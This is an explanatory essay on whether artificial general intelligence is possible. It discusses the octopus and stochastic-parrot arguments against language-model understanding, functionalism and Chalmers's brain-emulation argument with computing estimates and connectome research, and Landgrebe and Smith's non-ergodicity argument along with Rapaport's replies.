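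Their evidence from children is less relevant. Dutch children who watched German television did not learn German from it, and infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when the speaker was in the room, but not from television or radio. But television combines words with pictures, so the children who watched it had more than form to learn from. These studies suggest that children need interaction to learn a language, but they don't show how much a machine could extract from trillions of words of text.

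### How later models did

Evidence against the claim about arithmetic appeared two months before Bender and Koller presented their paper at a conference. In May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, a larger model that it had trained only to predict text. Given some worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got about 80 per cent of three-digit additions right.

Answers about everyday situations also improved. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) reports that when 80 prompts from 2020 were rerun on a newer version of the model, it gave far fewer bizarre answers and its mistakes tended to be subtler. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, critics have repeatedly listed simple failures, starting with GPT-2's claim that two trophies and another one make five, and then looked for harder ones after a larger model overcame them. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) notes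 that a larger model trained in the same way can sometimes do a task that a smaller one consistently fails. This counts against Bender and Koller's view that the amount of text makes no difference. The 2022 version of GPT-3 is weaker evidence than the original, though, because OpenAI had also trained it on answers written by people.

An experiment with the board game Othello also gives some evidence about what a network can learn from text-like data. In 2022 Kenneth Li, a computer scientist at Harvard, and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the game, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers could work out the position of the pieces from its internal numbers. When they altered those numbers to represent a different position, the network's predictions changed to suit the new one. The lists of moves therefore contained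 enough information to reconstruct what was on the board. Everyday life is much less orderly than Othello, so text may reveal less about it.

Defenders of the octopus argument often reply that a model's successes reflect text it was trained on. The web is full of advice about bears, and since 2020 it has also contained the octopus paper and its prompts. Researchers call it *contamination* when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. Some sceptics suspected that GPT-3 was also being helped more deliberately. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) reports that the model had given conflicting answers about whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes, including "That depends. Do you have a TV?" In March 2022 it gave the same sensible answer twice, as if from a script.

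These are good reasons to distrust success on any published question. They do not explain the success at arithmetic, because OpenAI searched the training data for 2,000 of its addition problems and found only 17. A system that has learned how to add does not need to store every sum, whereas Bender and Koller thought their hypothetical octopus could keep up with people's new thoughts only by memorizing infinitely many replies.

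Another defence is that readers supply the meaning themselves, as A did with "Cool idea, great job!" This is plausible for vague praise and much casual conversation, but it does not explain correct sums or working programs. Nor does it explain machine-made proofs that pass Lean's automated check, since no reader is there to fill in the gaps.

Defenders can also point out that current models no longer learn from form alone, because developers also train them on images with captions, people's ratings of their answers and the results of running code. Bender and Koller did say that meaning might be learnable from such data. They even counted unit tests in Java code, which specify what a piece of code should produce from a given input, as a partial link to meaning. But ordinary text contains plenty of similar material, including questions with answers and instructions with reports of what happened.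 Either this material counts as a link to meaning, in which case their argument hardly applies to any real language model, or it does not, and GPT-3 did something they had said no pure language model could do.

They handled translation differently. If a model trained only on separate texts in two languages learned to translate accurately, they wrote, that might mean accurate translation does not require understanding. Anyone who says this each time a program succeeds at a task ends up with Searle's position, which sets no limit on how well programs can perform.

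Even if Bender and Koller are right, their argument applies only to machines trained on text alone. An octopus that could see the islands could learn which objects the castaways call coconuts, and engineers can similarly train a computer on camera images as well as text.

### Parrots and sparks

In 2021 Bender and three co-authors introduced the term *stochastic parrot* for a language model, which they described as a system that strings words together according to their probabilities, without reference to meaning. This reasonably describes how a model produces text, but we can infer little from it about what the model can do. For instance, a model may have to work out the mathematics to reliably predict the next line of an unfamiliar proof.

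The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) introduces a public debate between Bender and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI about whether chatbots really understand. Bubeck was the lead author of a 2023 paper that described OpenAI's GPT-4 as an early, incomplete form of AGI because it could do new and difficult tasks in fields ranging from mathematics to law. His case thus rested on performance, which the parrot comparison does not rule out. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell acknowledges that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped to solve long-standing scientific problems. But she denies that language models must understand language as people do just because they appear to.

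Bender (2026) has since argued, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that people use the field's name as if it referred to a coherent set of present or near-future technologies, when it does not. If she is right, "artificial general intelligence" may be a confused term too. Her complaint is fair when applied to advertisements that use one label for chatbots, chess programs and face recognition. But people can still ask, without the label, how wide a range of tasks a single machine could do. Testing this would require tasks whose answers the machine could not have picked up from existing text.

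## Computational functionalism and the argument from emulating the brain

Searle thought that brains understand because of their causal powers, and that running a program cannot supply those powers. Functionalists instead hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so anything with the right organization has that state, regardless of what it is made of. If functionalism is true and a computer can have the right organization, it can have every mental capacity a person has.

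### States defined by what they do

Hilary Putnam developed this view in the 1960s, beginning with the 1960 paper in which he also criticized the argument from Gödel's theorem. He compared mental states to the states of a Turing machine, which are defined only by the machine's table of rules.

A drinks machine that charges two coins per drink is a simpler example. It has two states. In state A, a coin puts the machine into state B and nothing comes out. In state B, a coin releases a drink and puts the machine back into state A. These rules define state B completely, so it could be the position of a lever in one machine and a voltage on a chip in another.

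In 1967 Putnam proposed that pain is a state of this kind, though a far more complicated one. Injury usually causes pain, which leads to distress and attempts to get away. His opponents identified pain with a physical state of the brain. Putnam pointed out that they would have to find that same state in mammals, reptiles and octopuses, whose brains differ greatly. He thought it more likely that these animals share an organization. Philosophers use the term *multiple realizability* for the idea that different physical structures can produce the same mental state.

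Octopuses are weaker support for AGI than they may seem, because their brains are made of living neurons, as ours are. They suggest that a brain's layout can vary a good deal, but not that silicon would work. *Computational functionalism* is the further claim that the organization that matters is a pattern of computation. To assess this claim, we need to know what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation.

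### Programs and the things that run them

According to *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012, written in 1993), a physical system *implements* a computation if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. More exactly, we must be able to sort the system's physical states into groups, one for each state of the computation, so that the system reliably moves from group to group as the computation's rules require. In the drinks machine, when a coin drops, every lever position that counts as B must lead to a drink and a position that counts as A.

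The states of most useful computations have many parts, like the squares on a Turing machine's tape. Chalmers therefore describes each state as a list of values and requires each item to correspond to a separate part of the physical system. For a brain, these parts might be neurons. He calls the pattern of interaction among the parts the system's *causal topology*.

Many properties depend on more than this pattern. Metal parts that interacted as the parts of a stomach do would not digest anything. Chalmers argues that mental capacities are different, because learning and perceiving are largely a matter of what causes what. He concludes that anything with the same causal topology as a person, in a suitable environment, would learn and perceive. He gives the same reply to Searle's comparison with a simulated storm. Wetness requires water, but nobody has shown that learning requires any particular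 material.

### Replacing neurons with chips

Conscious experience is harder to define by its causes and effects, so Chalmers supports his view of it with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace one of your neurons with a silicon chip that responds to signals from its neighbours exactly as the neuron did. They repeat this until your whole brain is silicon. If the silicon brain had different experiences from yours, replacing some fairly small part of the brain would have to change your experiences.

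Suppose the surgeons leave the neurons of that part in place beside the chips and install a switch between the two. Flipping the switch might change your experience of red to one of blue. But the rest of your brain would receive the same signals as before, so you would not say or do anything different. You could not think that something odd had happened, unless thoughts can change independently of the brain's workings. Chalmers finds this absurd and concludes that experience depends on organization alone. A critic can reply that people might fail to notice a change in their own experience, however strange that would be.

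Whether AGI is possible does not depend on who is right about this. If every chip does its neuron's job, your mouth and hands receive the same signals as before, so you still solve equations and write letters equally well. This follows from the description of the chips and needs no premise about experience. A functionalist has to show that organization is enough for experience in order to show that a machine can be conscious, but showing that a machine can match what the brain does with its inputs is enough to show that AGI is possible.

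According to *integrated information theory*, a system's consciousness depends on how far its parts affect one another as a single whole. Campero and colleagues explain that any network whose signals travel only forwards, without loops, scores zero on this measure. Yet such a network can reproduce any pattern of inputs and outputs. So people who deny on these grounds that digital computers can be conscious have no reason to deny that these computers can match human performance.

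### The emulation argument

If engineers could copy a brain part by part, they would not have to discover the principles of intelligence first. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, builds an argument on this idea:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So there will be AI before long, unless something stops people from using that capacity.

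By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and by "before long" he means within centuries. The things that might stop people include disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention.

In premise 1, a machine is a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. Every other organ of the body appears to be one. Someone could deny that the brain is a machine by holding that a non-physical mind acts on it. Chalmers has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is non-physical, but he sees little evidence that anything non-physical affects behaviour in a way that nobody could copy. He doesn't think the question is entirely settled.

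Premise 3 is close to true by definition. Chalmers uses "emulation" to mean a system that reproduces the brain's internal processes closely enough to produce roughly the same behaviour, and he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. He chose that measure to set Searle's objection aside.

That leaves premise 2, which is much harder to establish. Chalmers supports it by saying that computers can simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that scientists keep improving their models of biological machines, with no apparent limit. But the first point is only about what is possible in principle, and premise 2 is about what people will be able to do.

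### What physics allows

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch stated the best-known version of the in-principle claim in 1985. According to his principle, now called the *Church–Turing–Deutsch principle*, a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. This is much stronger than the Church–Turing thesis, which concerns only what a person can work out by following rules. A brain is a finite physical system, so if Deutsch's principle is true, a universal computer can simulate a brain.

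The principle is a claim about the laws of nature, so mathematics alone cannot prove it. Deutsch noted that classical physics would violate it, because classical quantities vary continuously and a computer working by finite means cannot copy them exactly. He argued that quantum theory is compatible with it if the universal computer is a quantum computer, which he described in the same paper. If physicists discovered a non-computable process of the kind Penrose proposed, the principle would need revising or might be false.

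Simulating a quantum system on an ordinary computer can take enormous computing resources. A full description of 300 particles with two possible states each may take 2^300 numbers, or about 2 × 10^90, which is far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. So nobody will emulate a brain by solving the basic equations for all its particles. A practical emulation has to leave out most of the physics and represent larger things, such as neurons and the synapses that connect them. Deutsch's principle does not guarantee that such an emulation would be accurate enough.

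### Rocks and walls

Putnam later turned against functionalism. As Bishop recounts, Putnam tried to prove in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that any open physical system, such as a rock, implements every *finite-state automaton* that takes no input. A finite-state automaton has a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them.

Suppose the automaton alternates between states A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because light and heat constantly disturb it. Putnam could therefore label its successive states A, B, A, B, and the rock would have gone through the right sequence during that time. Other labels would make it match any other automaton without inputs. If implementing the right computation were enough to have a mind, rocks would have minds. Searle similarly claimed that his wall implements WordStar, an early word processor.

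Chalmers replies that such labels record only what happened to occur. A drinks machine implements its rules because a second coin *would* have released a drink, even if nobody inserted one. This requirement is very demanding for a system with many parts. With 1,000 parts and ten possible values for each, there are 10^1000 overall states, and the system must be disposed to move from each of them to the correct next state. A wall almost certainly lacks these dispositions. Chalmers admits that Putnam's argument can be repaired for automata without inputs, but he thinks this shows only that such automata are too simple to model a mind. He had developed the reply at greater length in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

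Other philosophers reject Putnam's conclusion without accepting Chalmers's account. Rescorla (2016), in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, proposes that a system implements a computational model if the model describes it accurately, which requires the system to follow the model's instructions reliably. Miłkowski (2011) objects that Chalmers's format is too narrow and neglects timing, which matters to real cognition. For example, a person can catch a ball only if the brain calculates its path in time.

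All of these accounts leave some ambiguity about what a system computes. Campero and colleagues describe a circuit that outputs 5 volts only when both its inputs are at 5 volts. The circuit computes "and" if 5 volts stands for 1 and 0 volts for 0, but it computes "or" if the digits are swapped. This is awkward for anyone who thinks a system's computations determine its thoughts, but engineers deal with it by choosing a convention and keeping to it.

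The dispute is about what makes something a mind, and it hardly affects AGI. Unlike a computer running WordStar, Searle's wall could produce a letter only if somebody wrote the letter first and then found labels that made the wall's states match it.

### Living tissue

Some critics doubt that anyone can separate the brain's organization from its living material. Campero and colleagues summarize several of their arguments, most of which concern consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth suspects that only living things can be conscious. He thinks the need to regulate the body and keep it alive shapes every level of a brain's biology, so a brain has no division like the one between software and hardware. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith stresses that a wiring diagram leaves out much of the brain's activity, including rhythmic electrical waves.

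If these processes don't affect what a brain can do, a machine built to do cognitive work can leave them out. If they do, an emulation has to include their effects, which requires more computation but doesn't make emulation impossible, as long as the processes follow laws that a computer can calculate.

The philosopher Rosa Cao makes a more specific objection: chips could not replace neurons in the way Chalmers describes. Neurons do more than exchange electrical pulses. A substitute would have to react to many chemicals, with a sensitivity that varied from place to place and depended on its history. It would also have to keep changing its connections. Cao thinks the laws of nature, not just the limits of present technology, tie these functions to the materials that carry them out. If so, perhaps only something very like a living cell could replace a neuron.

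This casts serious doubt on the thought experiment, but an emulation does not have to fit inside a living brain, and it can represent the chemicals as numbers instead of reacting to real ones. An AGI also does not have to be an emulation. Machines already translate letters and prove theorems without a metabolism, so a critic who thinks general intelligence requires living tissue has to explain which of the remaining tasks depend on it, and why.

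### Continuous quantities and noise

Digital computers work in discrete steps, whereas the voltages and chemical concentrations in a brain vary continuously. A computer has to round these values off, and in a *chaotic* system tiny errors grow very fast. To use invented numbers, an error of one part in 10^15 that doubles every hundredth of a second would be as large as the quantity itself after half a second, or fifty doublings.

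An emulation of your brain would therefore soon stop matching you thought for thought. Chalmers replies that random noise in the brain also changes the course of your thoughts. Mental processes can hardly depend on the tenth decimal place of a voltage if noise constantly disturbs it. So the emulation would do something you might have done if the noise had been slightly different, which is all that AGI requires.

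The mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that some equations for continuous systems have solutions that no digital computer can calculate, even from a computable starting point. Their result shows that "continuous" does not always mean "computable to any accuracy". But nobody has found a brain process that behaves like this, and noise would make it hard for a brain to exploit one. If brains did exploit one, engineers might copy it in an analogue device, as with Penrose's proposed process. (Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith raise a different difficulty, that nobody could obtain adequate equations for a system as complex as the brain in the first place.)

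### How much computing a brain would take

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the University of Oxford estimated how much computing power it would take to emulate one in real time. Their estimates depend mainly on how detailed the emulation is. The table compares some of these estimates with El Capitan, the fastest supercomputer in the public ranking of November 2025, which performed about 1.8 × 10^18 operations per second.

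| What the emulation represents | Operations per second | Number of El Capitans |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 1/1,800 |
| Individual neurons and when they fire | 10^18 | about half |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 | 5,500 |
| Chemical reactions within cells | 10^25 | 5.5 million |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 | 5.5 × 10^24 |

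Most of the experts at a workshop that Sandberg and Bostrom held thought the level of detail needed to emulate a brain lay somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the chemistry of cells. The most detailed level in that range takes about ten million times as much computation as the least detailed. An emulation can run more slowly than a brain, but at some levels it would be too slow to be practical. The supercomputer El Capitan would take about 15 years to emulate one day of a person's life if it had to represent the electrical activity within each neuron.

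According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), memory and the rate at which processors can exchange data are now bigger hardware obstacles to emulating a mammal's brain than raw speed. Researchers have nevertheless run networks of very simple simulated neurons that approach the human brain in size. These simulations test computers rather than copy anyone's brain, since nobody has mapped all the connections in a human brain.

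### The worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons by the usual count. In 1986 John White and colleagues published its *connectome*, a map of all its neurons and the connections between them. The work took about 15 years, and they had to piece the map together from several worms. It contained roughly 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 direct electrical connections.

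Forty years later, nobody has a computer model that does everything the worm does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has produced a virtual worm that can crawl. BAAIWorm, a more advanced model from 2024, connects 136 simulated neurons to a body with 96 muscles. It senses its surroundings and moves towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. Real worms also learn which smells go with food, search systematically when food disappears, and sleep.

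A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly or quickly each one affects the next. The BAAIWorm team checked its model neurons against electrical measurements of only five cells, and worked out the settings for the rest by grouping similar neurons. In 2023 another team stimulated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes other than those the connectome suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no simulation of the worm yet includes neuropeptides, an important class of these chemicals.

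The failure to emulate the worm is strong evidence that a connectome is not enough, because otherwise someone should have built a working copy long ago. It is much weaker evidence that emulation is unfeasible, because researchers have lacked the other measurements they need. They could not switch worm neurons on with light until 2005, and they still have not recorded 90 per cent of the animal's neurons at once. The field is also tiny, with fewer than 500 people in the world working directly on brain emulation, according to an estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues.

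### Flies, mice and people

Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a simulation of more than 127,000 neurons. Each neuron adds up the signals it receives, leaks some of the charge and fires when the total passes a threshold. The researchers took the number of synapses between neurons from the map and used predictions of which chemical each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. They fitted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, using what was already known about how flies respond to sugar. They tested 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, and 91 per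 cent agreed with experiments on real flies.

That is a striking success for such a crude model, and it suggests that much biological detail may not matter for some behaviour. But feeding and grooming depend on circuits that biologists already understood well. The simulated neurons are silent until something stimulates them, they do not learn, and the model leaves out direct electrical connections and most chemical signalling. An equally simple model might not be able to reproduce courtship or memory.

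In 2025 researchers released a connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with about 166,000 neurons. The same year, another group published a virtual fly that walks and flies realistically. Its controller is an artificial network trained to imitate recorded movements, so the virtual fly simulates a fly's behaviour but does not emulate its brain. Publicity can easily obscure this difference. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) cites a 2026 article in The Verge headlined "No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer".

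Emulating a mammal's brain is much further off. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest comparable map of human brain tissue also covers about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole brain. People have fully checked only 104 of the about 16,000 neurons in that sample. Images of a whole human brain at the necessary resolution would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives.

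The cost of mapping a nervous system has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Researchers would then have to infer how the neurons behave from their structure, because they cannot record every cell in a living human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues call that inference an unsolved problem and suggest solving it first in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can compare the structure of a nervous system with its activity.

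Physics gives good reason to think that emulating a human brain is possible in principle, but nobody yet knows whether people will ever be able to do it. AGI may not require emulation, because copying a brain probably takes far more computation than is needed to match its abilities. Emulating a person doing long division could take 10^18 operations per second or more, while a pocket calculator gets the same answer with a handful. Nobody knows whether the other things people can do could also be done with so much less computation.

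## Landgrebe and Smith's argument that complex systems cannot be modelled

Engineers who want to emulate a brain need an accurate description of it first. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, think that nobody will ever obtain one. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, conclude that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. In October 2026 they defended this conclusion against newer objections. Their argument has four steps:

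1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Nobody can obtain a mathematical model of such a system that is good enough to reproduce its behaviour.
3. Computers only run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. So no computer will ever have general intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" to mean more than complicated. They contrast complex systems with *logic systems*, such as a steam engine doing its ordinary job, whose behaviour can be captured by equations. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the seven properties they ascribe to complex systems. Elements come and go, different kinds of element interact in different ways, and several physical forces act at once. Energy flows in from outside, the boundary with the surroundings keeps shifting, and small differences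 can grow into large ones. Finally, complex systems are not ergodic, a term explained below. Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, give the example of a group of children in a playground, whose patterns of play can change at any moment for any number of reasons.

Landgrebe and Smith are materialists and, unlike Penrose, do not need the brain to contain a process that no computer could calculate. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) accept that the behaviour of a complex system might be computable if somebody knew its equations, parameters and starting state, but they deny that anyone can find these out. So although they speak of mathematical impossibility, they leave AGI possible in principle and deny that it will ever be practically feasible. Their claim is about what people can discover, which makes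 it much harder to prove than a theorem about numbers.

### Ergodic and non-ergodic processes

The argument in the 2026 paper depends mainly on the concept of ergodicity. A process is *ergodic* if its long-run average along one history equals its average over all possible histories.

The formal definition starts with a set of possible states, a measure μ that gives collections of states a probability, and a rule *T* that takes each state to the next without changing those probabilities. The system is ergodic if every collection *A* for which *T*^-1(*A*) = *A* has a probability of either 0 or 1. The equation means that no history ever enters or leaves *A*. An ergodic system therefore cannot split into two regions, each with a real chance of containing the history, that histories never cross between. In 1931 the American mathematician George Birkhoff proved what follows for averages. If *f*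 is any quantity with a finite expected value E[*f*], then for practically every starting state *x*, the time average

(1/*n*) × [*f*(*x*) + *f*(*Tx*) + … + *f*(*T*^(*n*−1)*x*)]

approaches E[*f*] as *n* grows.

A marker that moves round a clock face, one hour at each step, is ergodic. It spends a twelfth of its time at each hour, and if many markers start at random hours, about a twelfth of them are at each hour at any moment. Now suppose that each player draws one coin from a bag, where half the coins have two heads and half have two tails, and tosses it forever. Half of all the players' tosses are heads, but each player sees only heads or only tails. This process is non-ergodic because the set of all-heads histories has a probability of 1/2 and no player ever leaves it.

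Landgrebe and Smith use a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is ½ × (1.5 + 0.6) = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who plays many rounds gets each factor about half the time, and one gain and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor per round is therefore √0.9 ≈ 0.949, a loss of about 5 per cent.

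After two rounds, players who started with £100 have £225, £90, £90 or £36, with equal probability. The average is £110.25, although three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, a few enormous winners raise the average to about £13,150, while the typical player has 52 pence left.

### From the gamble to machine learning

A learning system is trained to make its average error on *n* examples small. Landgrebe and Smith write this average as

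*R̂*(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ),

where ℓ measures how far the system's output *f*(*x*ᵢ) is from the right answer *y*ᵢ. Developers want to know a different quantity, *R*(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)], the expected error on cases the system has yet to meet. The usual mathematical guarantees that the two will be close assume that the examples and the later cases come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, so the later cases will always include something that the examples did not.

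Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a program is wrong in 1 per cent of cases like those in its training data and in half the cases of a new kind. If the new kind later makes up a fifth of cases, the program's error rate rises from 1 per cent to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 10.8 per cent. Engineers call this problem *distribution shift*, and it causes failures in practice.

But a non-ergodic process need not produce distribution shift. The coin tossers' process is non-ergodic, yet each person's future is exactly like their past, so a program that saw one toss could predict the rest of that person's tosses. In Peters's gamble, the factors 1.5 and 0.6 are always equally likely, so a program could learn them from past rounds and calculate both the crowd's average and the typical player's loss. An ergodic process can also produce a shift. The seasons repeat in a cycle, like the marker on the clock,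 but a program trained only on July data may do badly in January.

Landgrebe and Smith concede that the gamble is far simpler than real complex systems. They have a better answer in their 2021 paper, which treats a changing *phase space* as a separate property. A phase space has a dimension for each variable that describes the system. When a child learns to swim or a language changes, new variables appear that the old description did not contain. This can make the future unlike the training data. But then their argument depends on the new variables, and the gamble and Birkhoff's theorem add little to it.

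Even when the distribution does shift, a program may still do well if the new cases share enough structure with the old ones, though success is no longer guaranteed. GPT-3 answered most three-digit additions correctly, although OpenAI found very few of them in its training data. But Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will be unable to cope with sequences of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, because most long messages that people send to a chatbot are sequences nobody has written before.

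Landgrebe and Smith could say that such messages only rearrange familiar patterns and that they meant something newer. To test that claim, somebody would have to specify how new a message must be before seeing the machine's results. Otherwise a critic could reclassify every success as familiar. Their earlier predictions suggest that this is a real danger. In 2021 they called spontaneous, humanlike conversation over a longer period unreachable for machines, and remarked that chatbots seemed unable even to book a room or a flight smoothly. Chatbots now keep up long conversations on almost any subject. In 2026 they still count language models as only partial models of a complex system, though they admit in a footnote that language models are very effective in software engineering if people carefully review their output.

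### Two theoretical defences of AGI

Some defenders of neural networks appeal to the *universal approximation theorem*, which several mathematicians proved in versions published in 1989. A network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function as closely as anyone likes, provided it has enough units and the inputs stay within a closed, bounded region. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network can produce it.

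Landgrebe and Smith reply that training may never find suitable weights, even if they exist. They add that new kinds of situation keep arising, that these may lie outside the region, and that there may be no fixed function to approximate. They are right that the theorem does not show AGI to be feasible. Polynomials, such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1, can also approximate any continuous function on such a region, but this is no reason to think that polynomials will become intelligent.

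Their point about fixed functions is weaker, because many responses to a changing world are fixed functions of a longer input. For example, the right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes, but a program can follow one unchanging rule to answer it if its input includes today's news.

The other defence is Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith call the principle a conjecture, and point out that applying it to a brain would require the equations and exact starting state for about 10^26 interacting particles and their surroundings. This objection does not apply to emulations that represent neurons or cell chemistry instead of particles.

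Landgrebe and Smith also argue that even an exact simulation of a brain would follow only one history, and so could not predict what will happen in an open environment. But the same is true of a real brain, and a simulation that did as well as the brain it copied would be an AGI.

### Rapaport's reply

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, answered the book in detail in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He starts by distinguishing simulation, which only has to match another system's outputs, from emulation, which also has to follow its procedure. If one program sorts a list of names by swapping neighbours and another does it by splitting the list into halves, they simulate each other but don't emulate each other, because they reach the same result by different procedures.

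Landgrebe and Smith claim that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software. Rapaport replies that many AI researchers aim only at simulation. There is also no generic human brain to copy. People's abilities vary, and a machine needs only to come within the human range. Simon, a philosopher at the University of Montreal, makes a similar point about hurricanes. Nobody can predict long in advance exactly where a particular hurricane will make landfall, but a computer model can still behave as hurricanes generally do.

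This exposes an ambiguity in the claim that computers only run mathematical models. Every program is a mathematical object, but it need not be a model of the person whose work it does. AlphaZero, for example, plays chess without being a model of any chess player. Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system, because even drugs that only partially disturb the brain impair its functioning. That is evidence that a brain needs its parts, but a different device might not need them, just as aeroplanes fly without the feathers that birds need.

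Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a machine must at least model the *behaviour*, and that human behaviour is too erratic for anyone to collect a representative sample of it. How serious this objection is depends on how accurate the machine has to be. According to Rapaport, the book claims that inexact predictions are not good enough for an AGI that does complex tasks in natural surroundings, and that self-driving cars need the reliability of mathematical proof. He answers that human drivers are not that reliable either. People also misjudge emergencies and miss puns. A self-driving car would be an improvement if it had fewer serious accidents than people do.

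Rapaport adds that an incomplete model can be better than a complete one. A balloonist who tried to track every atom of gas would be overwhelmed by useless detail. The crude simulation of a fruit fly's brain also worked well, though it left out most of the fly's biology.

Landgrebe and Smith do not demand perfect models. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, quotes their definition of an *adequate* model, which allows errors as long as they do not matter for the model's purpose. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare the machine models people can make of human beings to weather forecasts, which only partly emulate the weather. By their definition, a forecast can be adequate for deciding whether to carry an umbrella tomorrow but not for choosing a wedding date next year.

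This is a more reasonable position, but it no longer supports the claim that modelling complex systems is impossible in general. Whether a model is good enough depends on the task, so we have to find out for each task how large the errors are and how much they matter. Chaos alone does not rule out a good enough model. The motion of three or more bodies under gravity has no general exact formula and can be chaotic, yet, as Simon points out, NASA hit an asteroid 160 metres across at a distance of seven million miles.

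Rapaport's remaining objection concerns the word "cannot", which may mean that no *known* mathematical method can model complex systems or that no *possible* method can. He finds that Landgrebe and Smith give evidence for the first claim in their book and then assert the second. They repeatedly write there of "known" types of model and "existing" forms of mathematics, and in their 2021 paper they accept that suitable methods may be developed if mathematics and physics are fundamentally transformed.

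Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI with a perpetual motion machine. Physicists have a law that rules out perpetual motion, and logicians have a proof of Gödel's theorem, but Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable law or proof. They say that the discovery needed would have to be more far-reaching than the calculus, and they cite physicists including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that it will never come. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined the calculus either. He compares their argument to saying that people can reach the moon only by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

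The long record of failure to model complex systems is still a reason to doubt that anyone will soon write down the equations of a brain. Able people have spent well over a century on turbulence, for example, without finding equations that they can solve in general. This record is a much weaker reason to doubt trained networks, because people can train a network without first finding the equations. Landgrebe and Smith think that such "implicit" models will fail as well, but the record of large networks is short and includes a great deal of progress.

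Rapaport does not show that AGI is feasible. In 2023 he thought statistical learning would not be enough by itself, and he expected that researchers would have to combine it with programs that represent common sense in symbols.

### How people cope with a changing world

If learning from the past cannot prepare a machine for a changing world, it is hard to see how it prepares people. They too have only a limited past to learn from, and they deal with the same complex systems, such as storms, markets and conversations.

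Simon turns this into a dilemma. If coping means acting as well as somebody with adequate models of all these systems, people do not cope. They pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella because they cannot predict the weather, and most investors fail to beat the stock market. If coping means getting by with rough rules that usually work, people do cope, but computers can follow rough rules too, so Landgrebe and Smith have not shown that computers cannot do the same.

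Landgrebe and Smith answer that a human brain can respond suitably to a non-ergodic process "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. In their view, the brain is a complex system that, unlike a computer, does not rely on calculating with models. This would explain, without appealing to anything non-physical, how people could succeed where machines fail.

But people have had a lot of preparation. Evolution shaped their brains, and they spend years in childhood learning how objects and other people behave. Someone flying a helicopter for the first time does not respond suitably, however complex their brain is. A hurricane is also a complex system but has no intelligence, so complexity cannot be the whole explanation. Landgrebe and Smith would need to say what a brain does with its complexity and why no machine could do the same.

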